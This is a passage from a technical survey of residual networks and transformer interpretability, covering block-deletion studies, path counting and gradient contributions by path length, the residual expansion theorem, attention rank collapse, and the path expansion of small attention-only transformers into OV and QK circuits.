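In a trained 110-layer network, Chang and colleagues found that most blocks' outputs were tiny compared with their inputs, except for the first block of each stage. When they trained networks with more blocks, the average size of a block's output fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks, as it should if a deeper network covers the same distance in more steps.

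Small updates are enough to make a network degrade smoothly as blocks are deleted, without any voting among paths. A hypothetical network of 54 blocks, each of which adds 1/54 of its input to that input, turns 1 into 2.69. Deleting one block lowers the output by 1.8%, deleting ten lowers it by 17%, and deleting twenty lowers it by 31%. The order of the blocks does not affect the output. Because this network is linear, its output is exactly a sum of 2⁵⁴ path contributions. But every path computes a multiple of the same input, so one path cannot offset another's errors. A classifier that used this output would make more errors as the output drifted, and its error rate would rise smoothly because it is averaged over many images, even if each prediction flipped abruptly.

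The same goes for reordering when the blocks differ. With f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x², the two-block network turns 1 into 6, but with the blocks swapped it turns 1 into 4. The order accounts for 2 of the 5 units that the blocks add in the original order, or 40%. If we scale each block's output to a tenth, the network's outputs are 1.221 and 1.210. The order then accounts for only 5% of what the blocks add, because each block changes the other's input much less.

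The stronger claim that a residual network approximates a differential equation is much harder to defend. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, showed that the blocks must change gradually with depth, in addition to taking more and smaller steps. If neighboring blocks have very different weights, the gap between the network and the equation can stay the same size however many blocks there are. They also tried to train a 101-layer network on ImageNet with a method that reconstructs earlier states by running the network approximately backward, as one can with a differential equation, but the method failed. The explanation of the lesion results still holds, because it requires only that updates be small and that later blocks not amplify them.

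The readings make these predictions:

| Reading | Why most deletions do little harm | Deletions that should hurt | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of paths | Half the paths remain | Many blocks at once, whichever they are | Harm grows with the share of altered paths |
| Iterative estimation | Later blocks get a rougher version of the same features | The first block of a stage, and changes of size | Little harm within a stage |
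| Iterative inference | One small step down the loss is missing | Early blocks that build new features | Little harm among late blocks |
| Dynamical system | The stream shifts by one small update | Any block with a large update | Little harm where updates are small |

### Observations that separate the readings

Most of what Veit and colleagues found fits every reading in the table, including the harmless deletions in the middle of a stage, the smooth curves for multiple deletions and swaps, and the small benefit of stochastic depth. Telling the readings apart requires cases where the number of paths and the size of the updates do not change together.

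Jastrzębski and colleagues built two such networks. One had ten blocks and kept the same image size throughout. The other had thirty blocks and shrank the image between stages by averaging, with no learned layer on the skip connection. In both networks, the first few blocks changed the representation a great deal, by up to twice its length. Deleting one of these blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic, while deleting most of the later ones did little. Deleting any one block removes exactly half the paths, so the number of paths cannot explain the difference.

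An ordinary 110-layer network showed no such collapse. Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute this to the learned layers on its skip connections between stages. Those layers account for much of the change in the representation, and they remain when a block is deleted. The mild results of 2016 therefore depend partly on an architectural detail unrelated to the number of paths.

Refinement also suggests applying a block again to its own output, an experiment the ensemble view gives no reason to try. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of the 110-layer network for twenty extra steps, scaling down its output to keep the stream from exploding. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. This is only weak evidence for refinement, because there were just 51 such images on average,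 making the gain about five images, and the loss on the whole test set got worse.

Making blocks share weights is a more demanding test. If the later blocks of a stage do the same job, one set of weights should serve them all. Simple sharing failed because repeating the same operation made the activations in the stream explode. With separate normalization for each repetition, a 110-layer network with shared blocks had an error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10. The error was 6.99% for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights, and 6.13% for the unshared 110-layer network, which had three times as many. Repeating one block thus recovers part of the benefit of depth, but blocks with their own weights still do better.

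Chang and colleagues trained a network with 6 blocks, inserted a copy after each block, halved the output of every block, and continued training. They repeated this once to reach 24 blocks. The final network had an error of 7.10% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.58% for a 24-block network trained from scratch, and took 67 minutes to train instead of 114. Two blocks with halved outputs are evidently a good replacement for one original block, at least as a starting point for further training.

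*Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) compares blocks most directly, by examining the Jacobians of trained image classifiers. Blocks at different depths responded most strongly to the same directions in the stream and wrote back along those directions. The representation of an image moved through the network in roughly equal steps along a straight line. This alignment was absent before training and never developed in networks without skip connections. It would explain why reordering blocks does so little harm, since matrices that share these directions give the same product in any order.

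Stochastic depth, which Veit and colleagues had said encourages paths to produce good results independently, strengthened the alignment, making the blocks more alike. In a simplified model with two classes, Li and Papyan multiply out the product of Jacobians into one term per path and show that alignment maximizes every term at once. All the paths then support the same answer in the same way, which is nearly the opposite of an ensemble whose members make different mistakes. The alignment experiments used strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that increases alignment, so the alignment may be weaker in networks trained in the usual way.

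### Blocks as boosted classifiers

Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, kept the idea of an ensemble but changed its members from paths to blocks. Boosting trains a series of weak classifiers, each with more weight on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and adds up their scores. To apply this to a residual network, Huang and colleagues attach a simple linear classifier after every block. If oₜ is the score from the classifier at depth t, and αₜ is a weight, the contribution of the next block is

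hₜ = αₜ₊₁oₜ₊₁ − αₜoₜ

In the sum of these terms, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final score remains. The number of members grows linearly with the number of blocks, not exponentially.

The cancellation would work for any stack of layers with a classifier attached to each, so it explains nothing about skip connections. The substantive result is that training error falls exponentially with depth if each block improves on the previous score by at least a certain margin and a technical condition on the errors holds.

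Huang and colleagues used this to train a 25-block network one block at a time. On CIFAR-10, the network reached a test accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 80% for joint training with the same number of weight updates. Blocks can therefore learn a good deal without adjusting to later ones, though joint training reached 90.0% with about thirty times as many updates.

In ordinary boosting, each weak classifier takes the original input, so removing one leaves the others' scores unchanged. In a residual network, each block's input includes the outputs of earlier blocks, so Huang and colleagues describe the network as "not a naive (weighted) ensemble". Their version of boosting is closer to refinement than to voting. Jastrzębski and colleagues also connect this refinement to boosting, because one common form of boosting likewise adds each new member in the direction that lowers the loss.

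### Networks designed as ensembles

If the number of paths is what makes residual networks work, a designer could add paths without adding depth. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, did this by putting k functions side by side in each block:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ¹(yᵢ₋₁) + … + fᵢᵏ(yᵢ₋₁)

A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, about the same as a 110-layer residual network with the same number of weights. Abdi and Nahavandi took this as support for the ensemble view. The result counts against the idea that the 110-layer network needs its 54 refinement steps in sequence, since six blocks were enough. But small updates could also explain it, because if f₁ barely changes the input of f₂, running them side by side gives almost the same output as running them one after the other.

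Their other comparisons are harder to square with path counting. They trained three pairs of networks, matched in the number of weights and, by their count, in the number of paths:

| Ordinary network | Error | Network with four functions per block | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.75% | 8 layers | 9.28% |
| 68 layers | 6.27% | 20 layers | 6.31% |
| 110 layers | 6.02% | 30 layers | 5.89% |

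The shallow network is clearly worse in the first pair and slightly better in the last. Abdi and Nahavandi conclude that the wider design helps only above about 20 layers, so some depth is necessary however many paths the network has.

Their count is also questionable. They give a block with k functions 2ᵏ options, because each function can be on or off, but this counts possible subnetworks rather than paths. A single path can go through only one of the parallel functions or skip them all, which gives k + 1 options. By this count, the 30-layer network, with 14 blocks, has 5¹⁴ or about 6 billion paths. The 110-layer network has 2⁵⁴, about 3 million times as many, but was slightly less accurate.

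### Whether "ensemble" is the right word

The inclusion–exclusion terms that Yan and colleagues computed for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also show how much the blocks depend on each other. If each block contributed to the output independently of the others, all terms for sets of two or more blocks would be zero. In ResNet-18, the terms for sets of five of the eight blocks had the largest total squared size, while sets of up to three blocks accounted for only about 14% of the total. In ResNet-34, the terms for sets of ten of the sixteen blocks had the largest total squared size.

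This is strong evidence against independence, but it doesn't contradict the mild effects of the 2016 deletions. The terms include runs with most blocks switched off, where the remaining blocks receive very unusual inputs. Large terms with opposite signs can also cancel, so removing one block from the intact network still changes little. A network with eight blocks also has much less room for redundancy than one with 54.

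Yan and colleagues also multiplied the output of every block by a common factor, without retraining. At a factor of 0.95, ResNet-18 kept its original top class for 93.8% of images. At 0.8 it did so for 73.1%, and at 0.5 for only 5.2%. This result makes more sense if the blocks are successive steps of one computation, which then stops well short of the representation that the final classifier was trained on. If the blocks' outputs simply added up like votes, halving them all would usually leave the top class unchanged. The dominance of short paths would not explain the drop either, because in a linear network halving every block's output weakens a path of length 1 by a factor of 2 and a path of length 5 by a factor of 32, which shifts the balance toward the short paths.

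It is fair to say that a very deep image network behaves like an ensemble when it loses a few blocks, and Veit and colleagues claimed little more than that when they wrote "behave like". The view that blocks make small updates to refine a representation explains this tolerance better, because it also predicts which blocks the network cannot do without. A stronger case for calling the network an ensemble would need evidence that different paths make different mistakes, but the lesion studies measured only the error of the whole damaged network.

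## How does the number of paths grow with depth, and which lengths matter?

The 54-block network in the 2016 lesion studies has 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 18 quadrillion, but their contributions differ enormously in size. The gradient along a path that enters 40 blocks is a product of 40 slopes, so it is close to zero if those slopes are small. The number of paths is therefore of little use unless we also know how long they are and how much each length contributes.

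### Counting paths by length

A path of length k enters k of the n blocks, and the network fixes the order in which it meets them. The number of such paths is the number of ways to choose k things from n:

C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!)

For three blocks this gives 1, 3, 3 and 1. For any n, the counts for all lengths add up to 2ⁿ. Path length has the same distribution as the number of tails in n fair coin tosses, with a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2.

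With 54 blocks, the mean path length is 27 and the standard deviation is 3.7, and over 95% of paths enter between 19 and 35 blocks. Only one path enters all 54 blocks, and 54 enter exactly one. The spread grows more slowly than the mean, so in a network of 1,000 blocks, about 95% of paths have lengths between 469 and 531.

### Gradient from each length

Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient reaches the input along paths of different lengths in the trained 54-block network. For each length, they ran their single-path backward pass 1,000 times, choosing the blocks and batch at random each time, and recorded the norm (magnitude) of the gradient at the input. The norm fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks the path entered.

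They then multiplied the average norm for each length by the number of paths of that length. Paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which they call the effective paths, contributed almost all of the total but make up only 0.45% of all paths.

To test whether training needs the long paths, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images. Paths during training could therefore pass through at most 23 blocks, and their average length was 11.5. The error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training this network evidently does not require gradient from very long paths. The finished network may still use them, because all 54 blocks are active once training ends.

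### A model of the effective lengths

Suppose each block a path enters multiplies its gradient by the same factor r. The total for length k, if one adds up norms as Veit and colleagues did, is proportional to

C(n, k) rᵏ

Going from length k to k + 1 multiplies this total by r(n − k)/(k + 1). The total grows while that ratio is above 1 and shrinks afterwards, so it peaks near k = nr/(1 + r). The measured range of 5 to 17 has its midpoint at 11, and with n = 54, a peak there requires r to be about 0.26. With that value, the model puts 97% of the sum over all lengths between 5 and 17, so it reproduces the measured range well.

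The model also shows that the retraining test did not reproduce the full network's gradient distribution. Veit and colleagues chose 23 blocks so that the number of paths would peak near length 11.5. But gradients shrink along those paths too, and with the same r, most of the gradient in a 23-block network would come from paths of length around 5. The test was therefore harsher than intended, which makes its success more impressive.

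A bigger problem with multiplying counts by average norms is that gradients are vectors, which can cancel. Two paths that contribute +1 and −1 have norms that add up to 2, but their sum is 0. If N vectors of equal length point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about √N times as long as one of them. The total for length k would then be √C(n, k) rᵏ, which peaks at length 3 instead of 11 for 54 blocks and r = 0.26.

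The overall size of the gradient depends even more on the paths' directions. If all the paths pointed the same way, the gradient would be (1 + r)⁵⁴ times, or about 220,000 times, the gradient on the path that enters no blocks. If their directions were unrelated, it would be about 5.5 times that path's gradient. Veit and colleagues did not measure the directions, so their range from 5 to 17 is best read as an estimate for perfectly aligned paths.

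*The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) turned their argument into a proper bound. If no block can stretch a small change by more than a factor p, where p is less than 1, then all gradient terms that enter at least b blocks have a combined size of at most

pᵇC(n, b) + pᵇ⁺¹C(n, b + 1) + … + pⁿ

times the gradient at the output. The bound has to allow for perfect alignment, which makes it very loose. With p = 0.26 and 54 blocks, it would permit paths of 20 or more blocks to carry over 700 times the gradient of the path that skips everything.

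*The exploding gradient problem demystified* also points out that the argument does not need skip connections. One can write any layer as the function it computed before training plus the change made by training, and multiply out the gradient in the same way. If the changes are small, the short terms, which contain few of them, dominate. Residual networks make it easy to keep the changes small, but other networks can do so too.

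### Measuring whole groups of paths

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, avoided both the sampling and the cancellation problem by computing the exact sum of all gradient terms of each length. A path of length k through the first m blocks either skips block m or enters it. If S(k, m) is the sum over all such paths and Jₘ is the block's Jacobian, then

S(k, m) = S(k, m − 1) + JₘS(k − 1, m − 1)

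For 48 blocks, this takes roughly 1,200 matrix multiplications instead of a separate calculation for each of the 2⁴⁸ paths. The norm of S(k, 48) is the size of the group after its paths have partly canceled.

In a randomly initialized network of 48 MLP blocks, with normalization at the entrance to each block, the group of paths of length 3 had the largest norm. This agrees with the assumption of unrelated directions, under which Everett's formulas give a squared norm for length k roughly proportional to 3.2ᵏ/k!, which also peaks at k = 3.

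Training weakly aligns the Jacobians of different MLP blocks in the language model GPT-2. They were practically unrelated before training, but afterwards their average cosine was 0.18 in the small version and 0.15 in the medium one. In the small version, the sum of the length-1 terms was 1.78 times as large as it would be if their directions were unrelated, and perfect alignment would have made it 3.26 times as large. The corresponding figures for the medium version were 2.23 and 4.59. The trained models thus fall between unrelated and perfectly aligned, though these figures come from a fixed prompt and leave out the attention blocks.

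### Changes during training

Veit and colleagues measured a trained network, and the effective lengths may have been different earlier in training. Littwin and Wolf (2016) argued in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that these lengths grow during training. Using a model from the physics of disordered magnets, they found that interactions of length k enter the loss with a weight roughly proportional to C(n, k) βᵏ, where β depends on the scale of the network's weights. This weight is largest when k is a fraction β/(1 + β) of the depth, the same formula as above with β in place of r, and in very deep networks almost all the weight is on lengths close to this peak. In a 100-layer network, the peak is at a length of about 9 for β = 0.1, 33 for β = 0.5 and 67 for β = 2.

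A common way of initializing the weights puts β below 1, so at the start of training the paths that matter most are shorter than half the depth. Littwin and Wolf show that once training has gained what it can from short paths, the gradient increases the scale of the blocks, which gives longer paths more weight. This would explain how residual networks can be easy to train and still benefit from depth. The evidence is slight, however. The model treats the ReLUs along a path as independent coin flips, and the supporting experiment tracked the learned scales of a 10-layer network trained to distinguish 50 artificial clusters of points.

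In GPT-2, training seems to have opposing effects on which path lengths matter. Greater alignment between blocks favors longer paths, because there are more of them to add up. But Everett also found that the residual stream grows faster with depth after training than before, which reduces each late block's relative effect and favors short paths.

Short gradient paths do not imply a shallow computation either. Everett notes that neighboring blocks could learn to work together, with more blocks gradually becoming involved, so that a long chain of dependent steps forms without any gradient traveling its full length. A small gradient can also change the learned function substantially.

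### Which paths survive a deletion

Veit and colleagues used the effective paths to explain why their network tolerated the loss of several blocks. Deleting d blocks leaves C(n − d, x) of the C(n, x) paths of length x, because a surviving path must choose all its blocks from the n − d that remain. For 54 blocks, the surviving shares are:

| Path length | 1 deletion | 10 deletions | 20 deletions |
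|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | 0.0000003% |

Deletions remove a larger share of long paths than of short ones, as Veit and colleagues say. They add that many effective paths are still valid after ten deletions. About 2.5 billion paths of length 10 do remain, but the surviving share is small. If we weight every length by C(54, k) rᵏ with r = 0.26, ten deletions leave (1 + r)⁻¹⁰ of the total weight, or about 10%, and twenty leave 1%.

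This does not refute the explanation, because an ensemble can lose 90% of its members and still work. But 131 million paths of length 10 remain intact after twenty deletions, so counting only the effective paths explains the breakdown at that point no better than counting all paths.

### The residual expansion theorem

For the forward pass, Dherin and Munn derived a series that sorts the output by path length, at least in its first terms. They multiply every block's output by a number λ, so that block i turns z into z + λFᵢ(z). For n smooth blocks, their residual expansion theorem gives the final state as

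z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher

The first sum has one term per block. The second has one term for each pair of blocks i and j with i before j, and each term contains the slope of the later block, as in the first-order Taylor terms for two blocks.

The proof adds one block at a time. Suppose the formula holds for the first n − 1 blocks, and call their output X. The last block adds λFₙ(X). Since X differs from z by λ Σ Fᵢ(z) plus smaller terms, a Taylor expansion gives

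λFₙ(X) = λFₙ(z) + λ² Σ Fₙ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher

Adding this to X gives exactly the missing terms, which are the new block's own term and its pairs with all earlier blocks. The formula holds for a single block by definition, so by induction it holds for any number of blocks.

Dherin and Munn use the theorem to explain why very deep networks need normalization. There are at least C(n, k) terms of order k, and for a fixed k this number grows roughly as nᵏ/k!. In an ordinary network λ is 1, so nothing offsets this growth, and the output can explode as blocks are added. Setting λ to 1/n cancels the factor nᵏ, so the terms of order k have a total size of about 1/k!.

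A network with a single number as its state shows the effect clearly. Let each of n blocks add a/n times its input. The output for an input of 1 is

(1 + a/n)ⁿ = Σ C(n, k) (a/n)ᵏ

and the total for length k approaches aᵏ/k! as n grows. The earlier 54-block network with an output of 2.69 is the case a = 1. Paths of length 0 to 4 supply 99.7% of that output, although only about one path in 50 billion is that short. The most numerous group, with nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ paths of length 27, adds about 3 × 10⁻³². Adding more blocks multiplies the number of paths without limit, while the output levels off at 2.72 and its main contributions still come from paths of length 4 or less.

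### Scaling the blocks

Dherin and Munn tested the scalings on CIFAR-10. For comparison they also trained networks with batch normalization, which standardizes each feature using its mean and spread over a batch of images. The test accuracies were:

| Network | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, batch normalization | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| λ = 1, no normalization | 85.2% | did not train | did not train |
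| λ = 1/n, no normalization | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| λ = 1/√n, no normalization | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

The 1,000-block networks had half as many channels, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n does worse than 1/√n because it suppresses the higher-order terms too much.

That is plausible, but an explosion that depends only on the number of terms is hard to reconcile with the success of scaling by 1/√n. If a thousand blocks each added 1/√1000 of their input in the same direction, the output would grow by a factor of about 3 × 10¹³, and the network could not train. If the terms point in unrelated directions, their squared norms add instead, and the output grows by a factor of only about (1 + 1/n)ⁿᐟ², or 1.6. The terms must therefore largely cancel, at least at the start of training.

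*Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that a scaling factor of 1/√n suits blocks with independent random weights, while 1/n suits weights that vary smoothly from one block to the next, so neighboring blocks make similar updates. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* also concludes that 1/√n is enough to keep gradients bounded. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which 1/n lowered accuracy.

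Many large language models use neither scaling. Everett lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 among the models that keep λ at 1. These models normalize the input to each block, which has a similar effect. Because its input has a fixed size, each block writes an output of roughly fixed size at initialization. The stream grows in proportion to the square root of the depth, so each successive block has a smaller effect relative to the stream. By Everett's formulas, 48 random MLP blocks would enlarge the gradient about 17,000-fold without normalization and about fivefold with it.

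*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that deep networks make poor use of their later layers because the residual stream grows, so a late block has to write a very large vector to have much influence.

### Counting paths through a transformer

A transformer offers more choices at each attention block, since a path can go through any one head or skip them all. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of the smallest GPT-2, has 13 options per attention block and therefore 13¹² paths through attention alone, about 2 × 10¹³. Each layer also has an MLP block to enter or skip, which doubles the options to 26 per layer and brings the total to 26¹², or about 10¹⁷. Both figures count only the routes by which heads move content, not how earlier outputs affect where a head attends.

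There are far fewer pairs of components than paths. The same model has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which form about 11,300 pairs in which one component comes early enough to feed the other. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to about 47,000, but it squares the number of paths, to 10³⁴. An experimenter could test every pair in a model of this size, but not every path.

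Splitting attention blocks into heads also shifts the length distribution toward longer paths. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) counts C(L, k) Hᵏ paths of length k through L attention layers with H heads each. With 12 layers and 12 heads, the average path enters 11 of the 12 layers, compared with 6 if each attention block counts as one unit. In GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, the average path enters 95 layers, and 37% of paths enter every layer.

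Dong and colleagues conjecture that models dominated by long paths in this sense are less efficient, and they note that much smaller models had matched GPT-3 on some tasks. The path count can't support this conjecture, because splitting a head into two identical heads that each write half as much adds paths and raises their average length without changing the function the model computes.

### Attention paths and the loss of rank

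Dong and colleagues had a better reason to doubt long paths, which comes from what attention does to the vectors it mixes. They studied networks made only of attention layers. Let X be a matrix with one row for each token. A head multiplies X from the left by its attention pattern P, whose rows each add up to 1, and from the right by a learned matrix W. Multiplying out the layers gives, apart from a constant vector added at every position,

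output = Σ (P_L … P₁) X (W₁ … W_L)

with one term per path. A skipped layer contributes the identity matrix for both P and W. The sum is exact as long as one uses the patterns from the actual run, although each pattern depends on everything that came before it. The next section takes up what the terms mean.

Without skip connections, every path goes through all L layers, and the rows of the output very quickly become identical. The output then has rank 1, and the network can no longer tell one token's position from another's. This happens because attention averages the rows of its input X. If those rows differ from some common vector by a small amount ε, the attention patterns at different positions differ by only about ε², so all positions compute nearly the same average. The averages differ by an amount proportional to ε² times ε, or ε³.

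Each further layer cubes the difference. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007 over three layers. The proof requires fairly small weights, but Dong and colleagues observed the collapse more widely. When they removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the rows converged within a few layers, both before and after training. The MLPs did not prevent this, though without skip connections they received inputs unlike those they were trained on.

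With skip connections, the path that enters no layers carries X through unchanged, and short paths lose little. Dong and colleagues concluded that transformers behave like ensembles of shallow networks. They tested this on small models trained to memorize random labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of a set of points, making predictions from only the summed outputs of randomly sampled paths of the same length. Paths of length 1 reached accuracies above 80% on memorization, 60% on sorting and 65% on convex hull, while long paths did little better than guessing.

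The test shows that short paths are useful on their own. It is weaker evidence that long paths are useless, because a long path that corrects the errors of other paths would also fail when used without those paths. The test also covered only models with six layers.

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a result that skip connections are not always enough to prevent the collapse, and that the weights must also be large. However, large initial query and key weights can make the attention patterns too concentrated, a failure that *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes as entropy collapse. The paper shows how to avoid both failures by choosing the strength of the skip connections and the scale of the weights together.

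Paths through MLP blocks also lose rank, but in the gradient rather than the token matrix. Every matrix multiplication and every ReLU on a path tends to weaken some directions more than others, so a long product responds to only a few directions of change in the input. In Everett's experiments on CIFAR-10, networks with normalization after each addition lost almost all their gradient rank at great depth, and their accuracy fell to chance. Networks with normalization at the entrance to each block trained at every depth tested, up to 384 blocks. They kept their rank because most of their gradient bypassed the later blocks. According to Everett, shrinking the blocks' relative effect preserves rank but also weakens the long paths that would lead blocks to build on one another.

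## How is a small attention-only transformer expanded into paths?

Dong and colleagues used a sum over attention paths to study how vectors lose rank. Later in 2021, Elhage and colleagues used this sum to interpret the trained weights of small language models, hoping that each term would be simple enough to understand by itself. They credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure.

The models had zero, one or two attention layers, usually with 12 heads per layer. The residual stream had 768 dimensions, and each head had 64 of its own. Leaving out MLPs was by far the largest simplification, because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

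The equations also omit biases, which loses nothing because one can reserve a dimension of the stream that always holds 1 and store the biases as weights on it. Omitting normalization is harder to justify, because the models normalize the stream wherever a layer reads from it. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale are fixed operations that one can merge into the neighboring weight matrices. The division depends on the vector being normalized, but it multiplies the whole vector by one number, so it scales every path through that point equally. Elhage and colleagues therefore leave normalization out of the equations, and warn that the sizes of paths through different layers are hard to compare.

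### A head as two separate operations

A head computes its output in three steps. It multiplies the stream vector xⱼ at each source position j by a matrix W_V, which gives a value vector with 64 entries. For each destination position i, it averages the value vectors using the attention weights Aᵢⱼ. It then multiplies the average by a matrix W_O, which turns it back into a vector of 768 entries. In one line:

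h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The two matrices always appear together, so one can replace them with their product, W_OV. Elhage and colleagues then write the head as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product. As in Dong and colleagues' sum, the attention pattern A averages across positions, while W_OV changes the vector at each position separately. A ⊗ W_OV means doing both, and the order makes no difference.

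For example, suppose the stream holds a single number at each of two positions, 8 and 4, and W_OV doubles its input. The second position gives 25% of its attention to the first position and 75% to itself. The weighted average is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5, and doubling that gives 10. Doubling first gives 16 and 8, and their weighted average is also 10.

When two such operations follow each other, the parts that act on positions multiply together, and so do the parts that act on vectors:

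(A₂ ⊗ W₂)(A₁ ⊗ W₁) = (A₂A₁) ⊗ (W₂W₁)

The head computes its attention pattern with a second pair of matrices, the query and key matrices. The score for destination i and source j is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK is the product of these two matrices. For each destination, a softmax over the sources turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

### Multiplying out one layer

A model with no layers embeds each token with a matrix W_E and converts the result straight into logits with the unembedding W_U:

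T = W_U W_E

This is a table with a row for every possible next token and a column for every current token. It uses no other tokens in the text, so at best it can reflect how often one token follows another. Pairs of neighboring tokens are called bigrams.

An attention layer adds a factor in the middle, which contains the skip connection and all the heads:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

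Here Id leaves its input unchanged. The product has one factor per layer, and multiplying it out gives a sum with one term per path:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

This step, called the path expansion, produces 13 terms for a model with 12 heads. One is the direct path, which is the table from the model with no layers. Its Id factor means that no information moves between positions. The other 12 are single-head terms, in which A^h moves information between positions and the matrix in parentheses determines how that information affects the logits.

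That matrix, W_U W_OV^h W_E, is the head's OV circuit. It gives how much each source token would change each logit if the head attended fully to that token. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, gives the attention score for every pair of destination and source tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, uses "OV circuit" and "QK circuit" for the smaller matrices W_OV and W_QK, and adds "full" for the vocabulary-sized ones.

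If an MLP follows the attention layer, the expansion still works up to each neuron's input, with the neuron's input weights in place of W_U. It shows which tokens excite the neuron directly and which do so through a given head. The expansion stops there because the neuron's activation function is nonlinear.

### Frozen attention

Each A^h depends on the tokens through a softmax, so the sum is not linear in the tokens. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing new ones.

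With frozen attention, the logits at position i are

logitsᵢ = D[tᵢ] + Σ_h Σⱼ A^hᵢⱼ OV^h[tⱼ]

where D[tᵢ] is the column of the direct-path table for the current token, and OV^h[tⱼ] is the column of head h's OV circuit for the token at position j. Every A^hᵢⱼ is now a fixed number, so each token adds its own vector to the logits, and that vector doesn't depend on the other tokens. This is what it means for the logits to be linear in the tokens.

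The linear function is exact for the text that supplied the attention patterns, but it does not predict the model's output on other texts. When a word changes, the real model computes new scores, and the softmax shifts attention among all the positions, including those whose words did not change. The frozen version keeps the old attention weights. Freezing attention thus separates the effect of attending to a token, which is simple, from why the head attended to it, which depends on the QK circuit.

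### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can only affect bigrams. In a model with attention heads, it doesn't reproduce the full bigram statistics, because the heads capture some of them too. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often covers pairs that general grammatical rules wouldn't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

A single-head term links three tokens. When the model has just read "keep it in", a head may attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram because it allows a gap after the first token. The pattern shows up in two tables. The QK circuit has a high score for the destination "in" and the source "keep", and the OV circuit has a large entry from "keep" to "mind".

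A search for large entries found skip-trigrams that depend on how the text is split into tokens. For example, after "Israel", the token "K" raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Other skip-trigrams complete names. "Ralph" is usually a single token when a space precedes it, but otherwise it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and predict "alph".

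Most heads in the one-layer model mainly copy. They raise the logit of whatever token they attend to, in places where that token could plausibly come next. Elhage and colleagues counted these heads using the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copy.

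The measure is reasonable but not conclusive. A matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as evidence that a head copies on average. They also inspected the tables by hand and got the same result.

### Errors that one head cannot avoid

A head stores its skip-trigrams in two tables. The QK circuit links the source token to the destination token, and the OV circuit links the source token to the output token. Neither table links the destination to the output, so a head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

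Suppose the head gives "keep" 50% of its attention from "in" and 40% from "at", and the OV entries for "keep" are 6 for "mind" and 5 for "bay". Multiplying attention by OV entry gives the amounts that "keep" adds to the logits:

| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| at | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Even after "at", the head adds more to "mind" than to "bay". Changing the attention weights rescales a whole row, and changing the OV entries rescales a whole column, so no choice of numbers makes the head add more to "mind" in one row and more to "bay" in the other.

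The rest of the model can reduce such errors. The direct path could lower the logit for "mind" after "at" in every text, which would do little harm because "at mind" is rare anyway. Nanda points out that the model can also handle the two phrases with different heads, each with its own OV circuit. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* notes that this solution fails when the skip-trigrams that share a source token outnumber the heads.

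Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables, but did not measure how much they hurt the model's performance. The errors are interesting mainly because they show that the expansion can predict a specific kind of mistake from the weights alone. Someone who only watched the model's outputs would find that mistake puzzling.

### Large entries that do not matter

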